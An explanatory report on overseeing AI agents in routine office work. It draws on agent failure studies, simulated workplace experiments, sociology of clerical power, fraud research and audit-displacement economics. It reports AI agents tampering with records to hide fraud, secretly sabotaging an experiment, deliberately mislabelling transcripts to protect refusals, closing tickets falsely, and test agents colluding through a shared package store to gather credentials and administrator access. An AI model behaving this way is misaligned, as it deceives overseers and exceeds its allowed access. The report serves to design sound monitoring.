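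CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 shows the risk of deciding how closely to oversee a change by its label. The company released new versions of its security software, which runs deep inside Windows, in stages. But it sent "content" updates, which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour, to all customers at once. On 19 July, one of these updates required 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20, and computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, earlier updates of this type had caused no trouble because they didn't test the last input. The company's automatic checker had passed the faulty file on the assumption that the program would supply all 21.

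CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Most of the cost was therefore in C. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Rating the update by what it could do to a customer's computer would have given CrowdStrike good reason to release it in stages too.

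### Failures that users notice

All these cases came to light, so they are a poor guide to faults that nobody finds. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) present a wider collection in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used a language model to sort 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, and identified 4,367 that described at least one case in which an agent did delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types.

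Several of the complaints concern routine work. A customer-support agent marked tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed, because its users measured how fast it closed tickets. Another reported a job as finished when one of 15 files had not changed. A third gave out customers' names and reservation times.

The counts don't measure how common such failures are, because people post about what annoys or surprises them and the collection leans towards coding communities. Mittal and colleagues checked this with 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026, and found no correlation between how often a type of failure came up on Reddit and how many users said they had experienced it.

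Each user also read short scenarios for five of the types and rated how serious and how noticeable each failure was. Types rated more serious tended to be rated less noticeable, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the types rated hard to notice. If that pattern holds in practice, t tends to be longest where the damage is greatest, and reach would vary more across tasks than the damage alone suggests.

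But these ratings are impressions from 14 to 17 people for each type of failure, and many of them were imagining a failure they had never seen. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. This would tend to make rare failures look more serious and harder to notice, which may explain part of the correlation. Users also can't report experiencing a failure they didn't notice.

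Showing staff a list of concrete examples will probably turn up more past faults for a rating than asking them what has gone wrong. When the study's 73 users were asked to recall a failure unaided, they came up with only 14 of the 23 types. After reading scenarios, they recognised all 23 between them from experience.

### Deliberate changes in simulated offices

The real incidents above look like accidents or overeagerness. The best recent evidence on deliberate conduct comes from simulations published on Anthropic's research blog. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models from several companies in invented workplaces. Another AI system played the people, and a third judged the transcripts. Each model went through 20 runs in the workplace scenarios.

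In one scenario, a founder who is closing a startup asks an agent to do three ordinary office chores: send investors a notice, answer a question and tidy a spreadsheet. Tidying the spreadsheet means removing a line that shows a $35,000 payment to the founder. The researchers counted a run as tampering only if the model created or changed a lasting company record in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In one GPT-5.5 run, the altered spreadsheet's total exactly matched the amount in the notice, so a reader with only those two documents would have found nothing wrong. In these runs the founder committed the fraud, as in many human cases, and the agent made it easier.

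Agents also altered work on their own initiative. In a scenario where the agent had objected to an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The ten other models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

Another test concerned labelling, a job that AI companies increasingly leave to models. Each model read transcripts in which a different model refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had complied. The right answer was always no. The researchers used 18 transcripts and made 90 calls to each model under each version of the prompt. When the prompt said that a truthful label would help to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. Reversing the stated consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate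 from 74.4% to 3.3% on the same transcripts. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the Claude models' rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were below 15% even without the stricter definition.

None of these rates can be used to estimate how often models would fail in a real office. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produce failures and refined them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a situation that makes that model fail. Twenty runs is also very few. If a model had no failures in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends to about 16%. The transcripts for labelling involved refusals that Claude models tend to think are right, which makes comparisons between companies unfair. Models also sometimes suspected that they were being tested, and Gemini 3.1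 Pro said so in 12 of its 20 runs in the experiment scenario.

The change within a single model is harder to dismiss, because only the stated use of the label differed. It also affects how an organisation should rate its own safeguards. If a model's labels determine which transcripts a person reads, later work relies on every label, and a wrong one may let a fault go unnoticed. Automated monitors therefore belong on the list of routine tasks, rated at least as high as the most dangerous task they check.

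## Look for authority that builds up through routine work

A reach rating covers one kind of task at a time, so it can miss authority that an agent accumulates over many tasks. Each renewed token or scheduled job is too minor to prompt a discussion. Sociologists noticed the same problem with clerks and technicians decades ago, and their explanations suggest what an organisation should look for.

### How clerks and technicians gain power

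In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic argued that secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their rank suggests because they control access to people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other resources. A university secretary who schedules classes and orders supplies can make a professor's term much harder without making any decision that people would notice. This power tends to grow with time in the organisation and with a central position, and it shrinks when someone is easy to replace.

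Superiors often give this authority away. One of Mechanic's examples is a state mental hospital where ward doctors stayed briefly and had little interest in administration. The attendants took over some of the doctors' duties and in return gained a say in decisions about patients. If a doctor broke this unspoken bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped cooperating.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier tries to understand organisations through how people allocate and bargain over power. His best-known case comes from the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, where rules settled almost everything, including who did which job. The exception was machine breakdowns, which nobody could predict and only the maintenance workers could repair. Production workers had to stay on good terms with the maintenance workers, and supervisors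 couldn't judge the maintenance workers' repairs. The maintenance workers protected their position by keeping their knowledge unwritten, and the repair instructions disappeared from the factories.

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues built a general theory from ideas like these in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They trace power to the division of labour between departments rather than to personalities. They argue that a department is more powerful if it copes well with uncertainty, if its work is central and if others can't easily replace it. Facing uncertainty gives a department no power unless it can cope with that uncertainty. Its work is more central if it connects to more departments, and if the organisation's output would suffer sooner and more severely without it.

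The evidence for this theory is modest. A 1974 follow-up study of 28 departments at seven manufacturers found that coping with uncertainty was the best single predictor of power. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. Clegg argues in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory is still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect how power works inside organisations.

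It still makes a useful distinction for agents. An agent that runs a nightly table sync does central work, but it deals with very little uncertainty as long as the sync runs smoothly. An agent that also repairs failed syncs in ways nobody has written down is in much the same position as Crozier's maintenance workers.

### Stalin's appointments office

The best-known historical example is Joseph Stalin's rise in the Soviet Communist Party. Pravda's short notice *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922) lists the three members of the party's Secretariat and the hours when each would receive visitors. The Secretariat kept party records and assigned officials to posts. Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not especially prestigious at the time.

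*Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) describes the usual explanation of what happened next as a "circular flow of power", in which Stalin appointed local party secretaries and kept them in their posts, and they voted for him at party congresses. *The Leader and the System* (David-Fox, 2016) reviews Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, which still gives a large role to the General Secretary's control of party staff.

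Other historians doubt that the office explains so much. The party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, reports that the Secretariat could barely cope and, by its own records, mostly assigned officials "completely blindly". He found very little archival evidence that Stalin used the Secretariat to appoint people for their personal loyalty. Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, also thinks historians may have exaggerated the Secretariat's role, and notes that Stalin never attended its formal meetings from 1929 onward. That is weaker evidence about the early 1920s, since Stalin had already defeated his main rivals by 1929.

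Harris has a different explanation for why local secretaries backed Stalin. In 1923 Leon Trotsky demanded elections to all party committees and an end to appointments from above. Many local organisations were short of experienced people and paralysed by infighting, and the party's usual remedy was to move the quarrelling officials elsewhere. The secretaries saw Trotsky's plan as a threat to the little stability they had. If Harris is right, Stalin's support came more from a staffing service that local officials relied on than from a network of loyal appointees.

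The usual explanation is a reason to check who receives access from whom, while Harris's is a reason to ask who would object if the service stopped.

### What an agent could hold

An agent can hold close equivalents of all these sources of power:

| What the agent holds | Human counterpart | Sign of growing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Control of calendars | Mechanic's control of access to people | The agent keeps postponing or refusing the same people |
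| Choice of the data that reach a decision-maker | Mechanic's control of information | Nobody opens the documents behind its summaries |
| The right to grant permissions | The Secretariat's control of appointments | Other agents can work only with access that this one gives them |
| Scheduled jobs | Centrality in Hickson and colleagues' theory | More systems rely on each job and would fail sooner without it |
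| Processes nobody else can run | Crozier's maintenance workers | The agent fixes faults in ways that nobody has written down |

The calendar shows why a reach rating isn't enough. One wrong meeting time costs a few hundred dollars, but an agent that spends a year deciding which suppliers get to see the director could affect every contract.

Agents also differ from clerks. An organisation can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an agent that starts each run without memory can't build up relationships or grudges. But its permissions, saved notes and scheduled jobs remain, as do the habits of the people who rely on it, and a new model would usually inherit all of them.

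### Convenient dependence and sought authority

People become dependent on an agent out of convenience when they renew its permissions because that is easier than reviewing them, or when they forget how to prepare a file because the agent always does it. An agent seeks authority when it gets or keeps access that nobody asked it to have and that its task doesn't require.

Logs can help tell the two apart. They may show who initiated the grant, whether the task at the time needed it, and what the agent did when someone took the access away. If an agent restored a permission that a person had removed, or left a new one out of its report, that would be strong evidence that it was seeking authority. A request for broad access is much weaker evidence, because the agent may only be trying to avoid another interruption.

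The response should depend on how the agent gained the authority. If people created the dependence, they can remove the permission and teach a colleague to do the work. If the agent sought the authority, they should stop the agent, read its transcripts and look for similar behaviour in its other tasks. The permission itself is equally risky in both cases, since the agent could misuse it by mistake or an intruder could exploit it.

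Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that convenience and competition alone could take power from people on a much larger scale. In their view, economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and cooperation. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work because it is better or cheaper, governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

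They do not expect an obvious moment when people lose authority. Politicians might still make the decisions, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to companies that gave it up.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, objects that the most convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't reliably pursue what people want) or end with power in the hands of a few people. It argues that humans would still own the capital and receive the income from it, and that leaders with truthful AI assistants would hear about the danger in time to act. It also argues that keeping decisions from well-aligned AI could be a mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. But it accepts that AI could be somewhat misaligned without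 seeking power, and that this version of the story deserves some consideration.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of a gradual slide into powerlessness include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance and open conflict. Jedlička argues that a smooth slide is unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them and respond.

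These objections partly hold inside a company too. A manager can revoke an agent's token in a minute, but that is only practical if someone can do the work without the agent. Staff would probably resist an agent that openly took over their decisions, but they can't resist a change they haven't noticed. Dependence isn't always a mistake, since few large companies could run their payroll by hand. It is a problem when nobody chose it or the company has no way out.

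Even in a small office, power can end up with a few people, because authority that seems to belong to an agent may really belong to the employee or supplier who writes its instructions. The record of each standing permission should therefore name the person who controls the agent.

### What is documented for AI agents

There is good evidence that people leave agents with too much access, and some evidence that agents seek access for themselves. No public case appears to show an agent gaining lasting authority through routine work alone. The PocketOS agent got its excessive access from a token it found in a file, not by building it up over time.

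The closest case comes from OpenAI, which was running cybersecurity tests in July 2026 with agents it meant to keep apart. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

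OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such message to 12 May, during an earlier training run. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know that agents were using the store to communicate. Staff rebuilt the store, which happened to clear the messages, but agents had set up a new channel by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after an alert about unusual use of credentials.

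OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is authority-seeking, and some agents gained administrator access. But they gained it by breaking through controls, not by accumulating it through routine work, and there is no sign that they kept it after OpenAI responded.

The channel is more relevant to routine work. Installing software is routine, and every agent had a proper reason to use the store, so a list of permissions might have shown nothing odd. An organisation should also list the places where one agent can leave something for another to read.

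The lack of a reported case in which authority built up more slowly is only weak reassurance, because an organisation that never counts small permissions and habits would have no incident to report.

### A monthly count

Four monthly counts cover most of the signs in the table above. The figures should come directly from the access system and the job scheduler, because an agent's own list of its permissions would itself need checking.

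1. Standing permissions that the agent has never used or that no current task needs. Each action on each system counts separately, so reading customer rows and deleting them are two permissions. The log shows when the agent last used a permission, but the person responsible for the task has to say whether it is still necessary.
2. Permissions that agents have granted to other agents. These include access that a new agent inherits from the one that started it. Shared storage where several agents can write belongs on a list next to this count.
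3. Processes that no person can run. Someone should try to run each process from the written instructions, without the agent's help, because people may overestimate what they remember. A small company could test two or three a month.
4. Decisions that rest on one agent's summary. A decision counts if nobody involved opened the documents behind the summary. A second agent's opinion doesn't change this if that agent read only the first one's summary.

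Adding the four counts together makes little sense, since one permission to delete backups matters more than ten to read low-risk documents. Reach ratings can show which items to deal with first. Some unused permissions are worth keeping for emergencies, with a recorded reason and expiry date. Separation of duties, which stops whoever requests access from also approving it, should keep the second count low. The counts don't cover control of calendars, so someone should occasionally ask whom the agent has turned away.

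### Two months in the invented office

Suppose the operations team takes its first count at the end of April, a month after the office agent cleaned up the customer table, and its second at the end of May.

| Count | End of April | End of May |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions never used or no longer needed | 9 of 24 | 2 of 20 |
| Permissions granted by one agent to another | 0 of 24 | 4 of 20 |
| Processes that no person can run | 2 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
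| Contract decisions resting on the agent's memo alone | 5 of 12 | 7 of 10 |

As of April, the agent has never used six of the nine surplus permissions. The other three are left over from the clean-up and allow it to delete rows, the whole customer table and the backups. The team removes eight and keeps the right to restore a backup, which the agent might need in an emergency. The most damage the agent can now do with a renewed token is to shift the bank accounts by one row, so the estimated reach of a renewal falls from $210,000 to about $27,000.

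No one can run the customer sync or the monthly refund file by hand. An administrator tries to run the sync from the written instructions but fails because the instructions don't explain how to match customer numbers between the two databases. The administrator corrects the instructions and then succeeds.

In May the company adds a second agent to send invoices, and the manager tells the office agent to give it whatever it needs. The office agent grants it four permissions. Three make sense for invoicing: reading customer records, creating invoices and sending email. The fourth lets the new agent edit staff calendars. That can't do much damage, but nobody asked for it, so the team reads the transcript. The office agent had copied the permission from its own list, which looks like carelessness. The team removes the permission and requires a person to approve any future grants.

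There are still two processes that nobody can run, but the sync is no longer one of them and the new invoice run now is. The team would have missed this change if it had recorded only the totals.

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because the manager still reads every memo as carefully as before and the review figures haven't changed. But the memos have been good for months, so the manager and the lawyer now seldom open the contracts. Choosing which clauses to mention is a routine part of writing a memo, but in seven of ten cases that choice now determines what the company knows about its contract. A quick remedy is for the lawyer to compare two randomly chosen clauses from each contract with the memo.

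## Learn where human insiders act and how they are caught

No public case shows an AI agent slowly gaining authority through routine work, but investigators have recorded thousands of cases in which human insiders, people with access to their employer's money, records or systems, abused routine duties. These cases are the best available evidence on whether faults in routine work last longer than other faults, and whether misconduct shifts to routine work when supervisors watch something else.

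### What fraud examiners find

The largest collection is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each investigator who answered the survey described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

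| Scheme | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, such as bribes and conflicts of interest | 45% | $150,000 | 12 months |
| Theft of goods and other non-cash assets | 23% | $75,000 | 12 months |
| False or inflated bills | 21% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| False expense claims | 13% | $36,000 | 18 months |
| Tampering with cheques and payments | 10% | $114,000 | 13 months |
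| Payroll fraud | 10% | $63,000 | 13 months |
| False financial statements | 6% | $1,000,000 | 24 months |

Frauds in billing, expenses, payments and payroll, which are all routine work, lasted slightly longer than the median, though one case can involve several schemes. False financial statements, which depend much more on judgment, lasted longest and cost the most, so these figures don't show that routine work hides fraud best. Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. The rank of the person committing the fraud seems to matter more than whether the work is routine, perhaps because senior people can override checks and few colleagues dare to question them.

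Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Automated transaction monitoring found 3%, and external audits found only 2%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all cases. Customers and suppliers sent about a third of the tips and exposed another 14%.

These shares cover only the frauds that were discovered, so they aren't catch rates. If a company suffers 100 frauds and discovers 40 of them, 17 through tips, then tips account for about 43% of the discoveries but exposed only 17% of the frauds. Nobody knows how many frauds actually stay hidden, and the hidden ones may well be concentrated in records that nobody reads. The sample also leans towards big losses, because investigators chose their largest cases.

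Unannounced checks look useful. The median fraud lasted 8 months and cost $74,000 where the employer used surprise audits, compared with 16 months and $149,000 where it did not. However, ACFE found lower losses with all 18 safeguards it studied, and a written code of conduct was associated with the same 50% reduction as surprise audits. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. More likely, well-run organisations have more safeguards of every kind and also catch fraud sooner, which would explain part of the result for surprise audits too.

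### Ordinary commands were usually enough

Two studies from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, show in more detail how insiders at financial firms worked. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), conducted with the US Secret Service, examined 23 incidents from 1996 to 2002. In 87% of them, the insiders used simple commands that the system offered to legitimate users. For example, two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports took money to delete bad entries and invent good ones, causing losses of more than $215,000. Each edit looked like their normal work, so a tool that searches for break-ins would not have detected it.

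Sabotage differed from fraud in that people in technical jobs carried out all four cases, including one in which a hidden program deleted 10 billion files. The two may therefore exploit different duties.

The later study, by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), also called *Insider Threat Study*, covers 80 fraud cases from 2005 onwards, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. In 57 of the 80 cases (71%), the fraud relied on authorised access or on a non-technical way around a procedure. In the 47 insider cases with complete dates, the fraud went undiscovered for an average of almost 32 months. A few very long cases can raise an average, so this figure doesn't contradict the fraud examiners' median of 12 months.

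Fraud by accountants lasted 41 months on average, compared with 10 months for fraud by customer service staff. Cummings and colleagues suggest that accountants were often both the first and the last people to check the books, whereas others could audit customer service work more easily. This somewhat supports the idea that faults last longer where nobody else reads the result. But the comparison covers only six accountants and 14 customer service employees, and the accountants may also have been better at hiding what they did.

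Long frauds usually consisted of many small thefts. Those that lasted at least 32 months included 132 thefts on average, or 58 excluding one case with 756. An approval rule that applies only above $10,000 can miss such thefts, and the people it should stop usually know the limit. They may also know when to expect audits. One insider, who told Randazzo and colleagues that audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, committed the fraud at other times.

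The CERT studies differ on how often audits catch insiders. In the earlier study, auditing or monitoring procedures detected 22% of cases and customers detected 35%. In the later one, audits detected 41% and software only 6%. Differences in definitions and in the selection of cases may explain some of the gap. Almost all of the insider cases in the later study ended in a conviction, and an audit is more likely than a vague suspicion to produce the documents that prosecutors need. An office should therefore be cautious about using either figure to set its audit budget.

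### Barings, WorldCom and Dixon

Three well-known frauds show how routine records can hide a very large loss. They are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Nick Leeson traded futures for the British bank Barings in Singapore and also ran the office that confirmed the trades, made the payments and recorded the results. From 1992, he moved losses into account 88888, which was supposed to hold small errors. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision later put the hidden losses at £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million a year later and £827 million in late February 1995. Barings could not survive the losses, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1.

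Head office had seen large reported profits and kept sending money to cover the trades. If someone independent had matched those payments to clients' actual positions, the account would have been much harder to hide. In 1994 an internal audit warned that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement, but a review only helps if someone acts on it, and Barings didn't separate the jobs in time to prevent its failure.

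Senior managers at WorldCom, an American telephone company, started a fraud that depended on routine bookkeeping. The company's payments to other networks for carrying its calls were everyday expenses, but staff acting for the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, recorded billions of dollars of them as long-term investments. This raised reported profit, because a $100 expense reduces this year's profit by $100, but only by $10 if the company spreads it over ten years.

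Staff made the change with journal entries, which move an amount from one category in the accounts to another. A large company makes thousands of them, and few people outside the accounts department read them. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at WorldCom found the fraud by searching the accounting system for the transfers. The company announced $3.8 billion of false accounting that June, and a later investigation for its board found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. Auditing standards now require auditors to test journal entries.

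Careful reading of WorldCom's published profits would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the figures agreed with the falsified books. The case also makes the boundary between judgment-heavy and routine work less clear, because executives decided to mislead investors but the evidence was in entries that looked like ordinary clerical work. A company that reviews only its executives' decisions could miss how staff carry them out.

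Rita Crundwell was the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people. Between December 1990 and April 2012 she stole $53.7 million, an average of about $2.5 million a year. She opened a bank account that appeared to belong to the city, wrote fake invoices from the state government, and moved city money into the account to pay them. When officials asked why the city was short of cash, she blamed late payments from the state.

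The fraud came to light because Crundwell took extended leave in autumn 2011. While Crundwell was away, the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, asked the bank for all of the city's statements, noticed the unfamiliar account and told the mayor, who contacted the FBI. Annual audits had missed the fraud for two decades. ACFE found a median fraud duration of 8 months at organisations that rotated jobs or required staff to take holidays, compared with 12 months elsewhere. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for surprise audits, but Dixon shows how the safeguard can work, since someone else has to open the records while the usual employee is away.

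### Why organisations miss what they could see

Even strict organisations overlook insider threats. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected failures from nuclear sites, armies, banks and spy agencies. They warn managers against trusting staff merely because they are well liked or passed a background check, assuming that insiders won't work together, and relying on one safeguard. They chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show which safeguards work best.

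Several cases involve safeguards that provided little protection in practice. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff had to pass two radiation monitors on the way to a vault. Every Thursday, the institute switched off the more sensitive one because work in the next building triggered it. Any employee who wanted to steal material would have known which day to choose. An office could create a similar gap if an administrator paused an automated monitor during each month-end transfer because it produced too many warnings.

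In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the guards had largely stopped responding because a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras they needed to check alarms had been broken for months. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider could also have exploited the guards' habit of ignoring alarms.

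Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close review. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one collection of cases from guarded non-nuclear sites. An AI agent under review therefore shouldn't be able to read the monitor's settings or see which tasks people have selected for review.

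### Does misconduct move when checks tighten?

Case files can't answer this question, but economists have studied what village officials, importers and companies did when the checks on them changed.

#### Road projects in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4%. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction started that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

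To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. About 27.7% of spending on the main items was missing in villages without the extra audits, and 19.2% in villages with them. Olken calculated the effect in several ways and concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or about 30%. The estimates are somewhat uncertain, and one is only 4.8 points.

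The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but didn't check whom officials had hired. In the audited villages, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their own relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another, but officials who expected an audit may simply have wanted workers they could trust. Even if the jobs were favours, they don't appear to have cancelled the gain, since hiring a relative who does the work costs the village much less than paying for gravel that never arrives.

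Even in villages without extra audits, officials cheated mostly on the figure that was harder to check. They reported prices almost accurately, and nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what a load of rock costs, but measuring the rock inside a finished road requires digging.

The savings from the audits still more than justified their cost, according to Olken's 2005 working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*. The audits seem to have worked mainly as a threat, since villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during it. Punishment probably mattered too. Auditors reported some problem in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were missing documents or ignored procedures, which aren't enough to prove theft.

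#### Customs inspections in the Philippines

Dean Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008) studies importers who could easily change methods. The Philippines had hired a private company to inspect goods from certain countries before shipment, so that importers couldn't understate the goods' value. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers could avoid inspection by keeping shipments small. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $500. Yang compared imports from the inspected countries with imports from other countries, before and after the change.

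Importers made less use of small shipments, as the government intended. But more goods from the affected countries entered through export processing zones, which are duty-free areas for companies that make goods for export. The shift amounted to about 2.7% of all imports from those countries. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same, so it is unclear whether the reform reduced it.

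More trade moved where tariffs were high and import volumes were large. That makes sense if changing methods has a fixed cost, such as arranging access to a zone. An importer won't spend $5,000 to keep avoiding $500 in duty, but might to keep avoiding $50,000.

Customs inspections can still be useful. In *Integrity for Hire*, a separate study of many countries, Yang found that governments generally collected more import duty after hiring private inspectors. The Philippine reform closed one gap in an existing system but left a larger one open.

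#### Tax notices in Ecuador

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found an almost complete offset. Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' reported revenue with information from other sources, such as their customers, then sent notices asking companies that had reported too little to correct their tax returns. The study uses these notices as a natural experiment, meaning that the authority, not the researchers, decided who received them.

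Companies that amended their returns reported more revenue, and if the notice stated the authority's estimate, they tended to match it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Companies pay tax on profit, so $100 of extra revenue added only $4 of taxable profit, which meant $1 of tax instead of $25 at the 25% rate of the time.

Some of the added costs may have been real, since a company that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But the tax authority could verify costs much less easily than revenue, which made costs a convenient place for companies to adjust. Tax collection still rose slightly, and because a notice costs little to send, even that small gain may have been worth the effort. Checking both revenue and costs would still have been a better test of whether companies were paying what they owed.

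#### When a shift cancels the gain

| | Indonesia | Philippines | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people checked more closely | Village road accounts | Small import shipments | Company revenue |
| Effect on the checked activity | Missing spending fell by about 8 points | Fewer small shipments | Reported revenue rose |
| What changed elsewhere | More jobs for officials' relatives | More imports through duty-free zones, about 2.7% of the total | Reported costs rose by 96 cents per dollar of revenue |
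| Overall result | Savings exceeded the cost of the audits | No clear change in duty avoidance | Slightly more tax |

The results differ because some kinds of cheating have better substitutes than others. A company can cut its tax bill as much by inventing costs as by hiding revenue, and inventing costs is easy. Giving a cousin a job, by contrast, is a poor replacement for stealing cash. If R is the harm that tighter checks remove from one activity and s is the share that moves elsewhere, the net benefit is R × (1 − s). In Ecuador s was 0.96, measured in reported income. At that rate, a company that expected its new checks to prevent $10,000 of losses would gain only $400.

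To guess how large s is, an organisation can ask what else would benefit the person or agent it is checking in the same way. Suppose an employee uses the office agent to favour a supplier. If the lawyer starts comparing every contract memo with the contract, the employee could have the agent approve inflated invoices instead. Moving the supplier's meetings to better times would be a much weaker substitute. The organisation should therefore add checks on invoices and memos at the same time, but it may not need to add them for the calendar.

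In these studies, people shifted misconduct between lines in the same accounts or between routes through the same customs service. None of the studies tests whether misconduct moves from judgment-heavy work to routine work. They make displacement a realistic concern, especially between activities that serve the same purpose, but they don't show that misconduct usually moves to routine office tasks.

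### What carries over to AI agents

The findings about human insiders that apply best to AI agents concern access. A credit union employee and an agent can both misuse an ordinary "update record" command, which looks normal in the log either way. It is also dangerous to let either one control both an activity and the only record of it. Other findings depend on how people behave, so applying them to agents requires more care.

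#### Logs and reruns

Agents usually leave fuller records than employees do, so investigators have less to reconstruct from documents and interviews. But logs have mostly helped after someone became suspicious. In the cases that Randazzo and colleagues studied, system logs helped identify the insider in 74% of cases, while auditing and monitoring initially detected far fewer.

A log is more useful if it connects each change to its reason. When the office agent replaces a customer's bank account number, the log could include a link to the customer's request. A script can then search for changes that lack this link. The agent must not be able to edit the log or the script. One currency trader in the same study had written much of the software that the bank used to record and audit trades, and changed it over time to hide more than $600 million in losses.

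An organisation can also repeat an agent's work, which it can't do with an employee's past decisions. An administrator could save a copy of Tuesday's databases, rerun the customer sync on it and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one run is wrong. Matching results may still be wrong, because the agent may repeat the same fault each time, but a comparison with the sales database could reveal that. Reruns can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a hundred runs, twenty reruns have about an 82% chance of missing it.

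#### Copies with the same fault

Human insiders often act alone. In the 2012 CERT study, 16% of the fraud cases involved collusion, and only one case involved cooperation between insiders. The fraud examiners found two or more perpetrators in 49% of their cases, and the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Differences between the two samples may explain much of the gap between 16% and 49%.

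Copies of one model can produce a similar problem without cooperating, because they may all misread the same instruction or behave badly in the same situation. This weakens the traditional rule that two people must approve a risky action. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults for unrelated reasons, both will miss 4% of them. If they are copies that miss the same faults, both will miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. A person or a model from another company would probably be a better second reviewer, although different models can share weaknesses too.

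Agents may also cooperate directly, as OpenAI's test agents did through a shared software store in July 2026. But when copies of an agent share a fault, investigators who find it in one transcript can search the records of every other copy for the same pattern.

#### Missing tips

The loss of tips may be the biggest gap. Employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the cases in the fraud examiners' survey. If agents take over the accounts department, fewer colleagues will be there to notice an odd invoice. The usual personal warning signs will be missing too. ACFE reports that 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means, but agents have no personal spending to notice.

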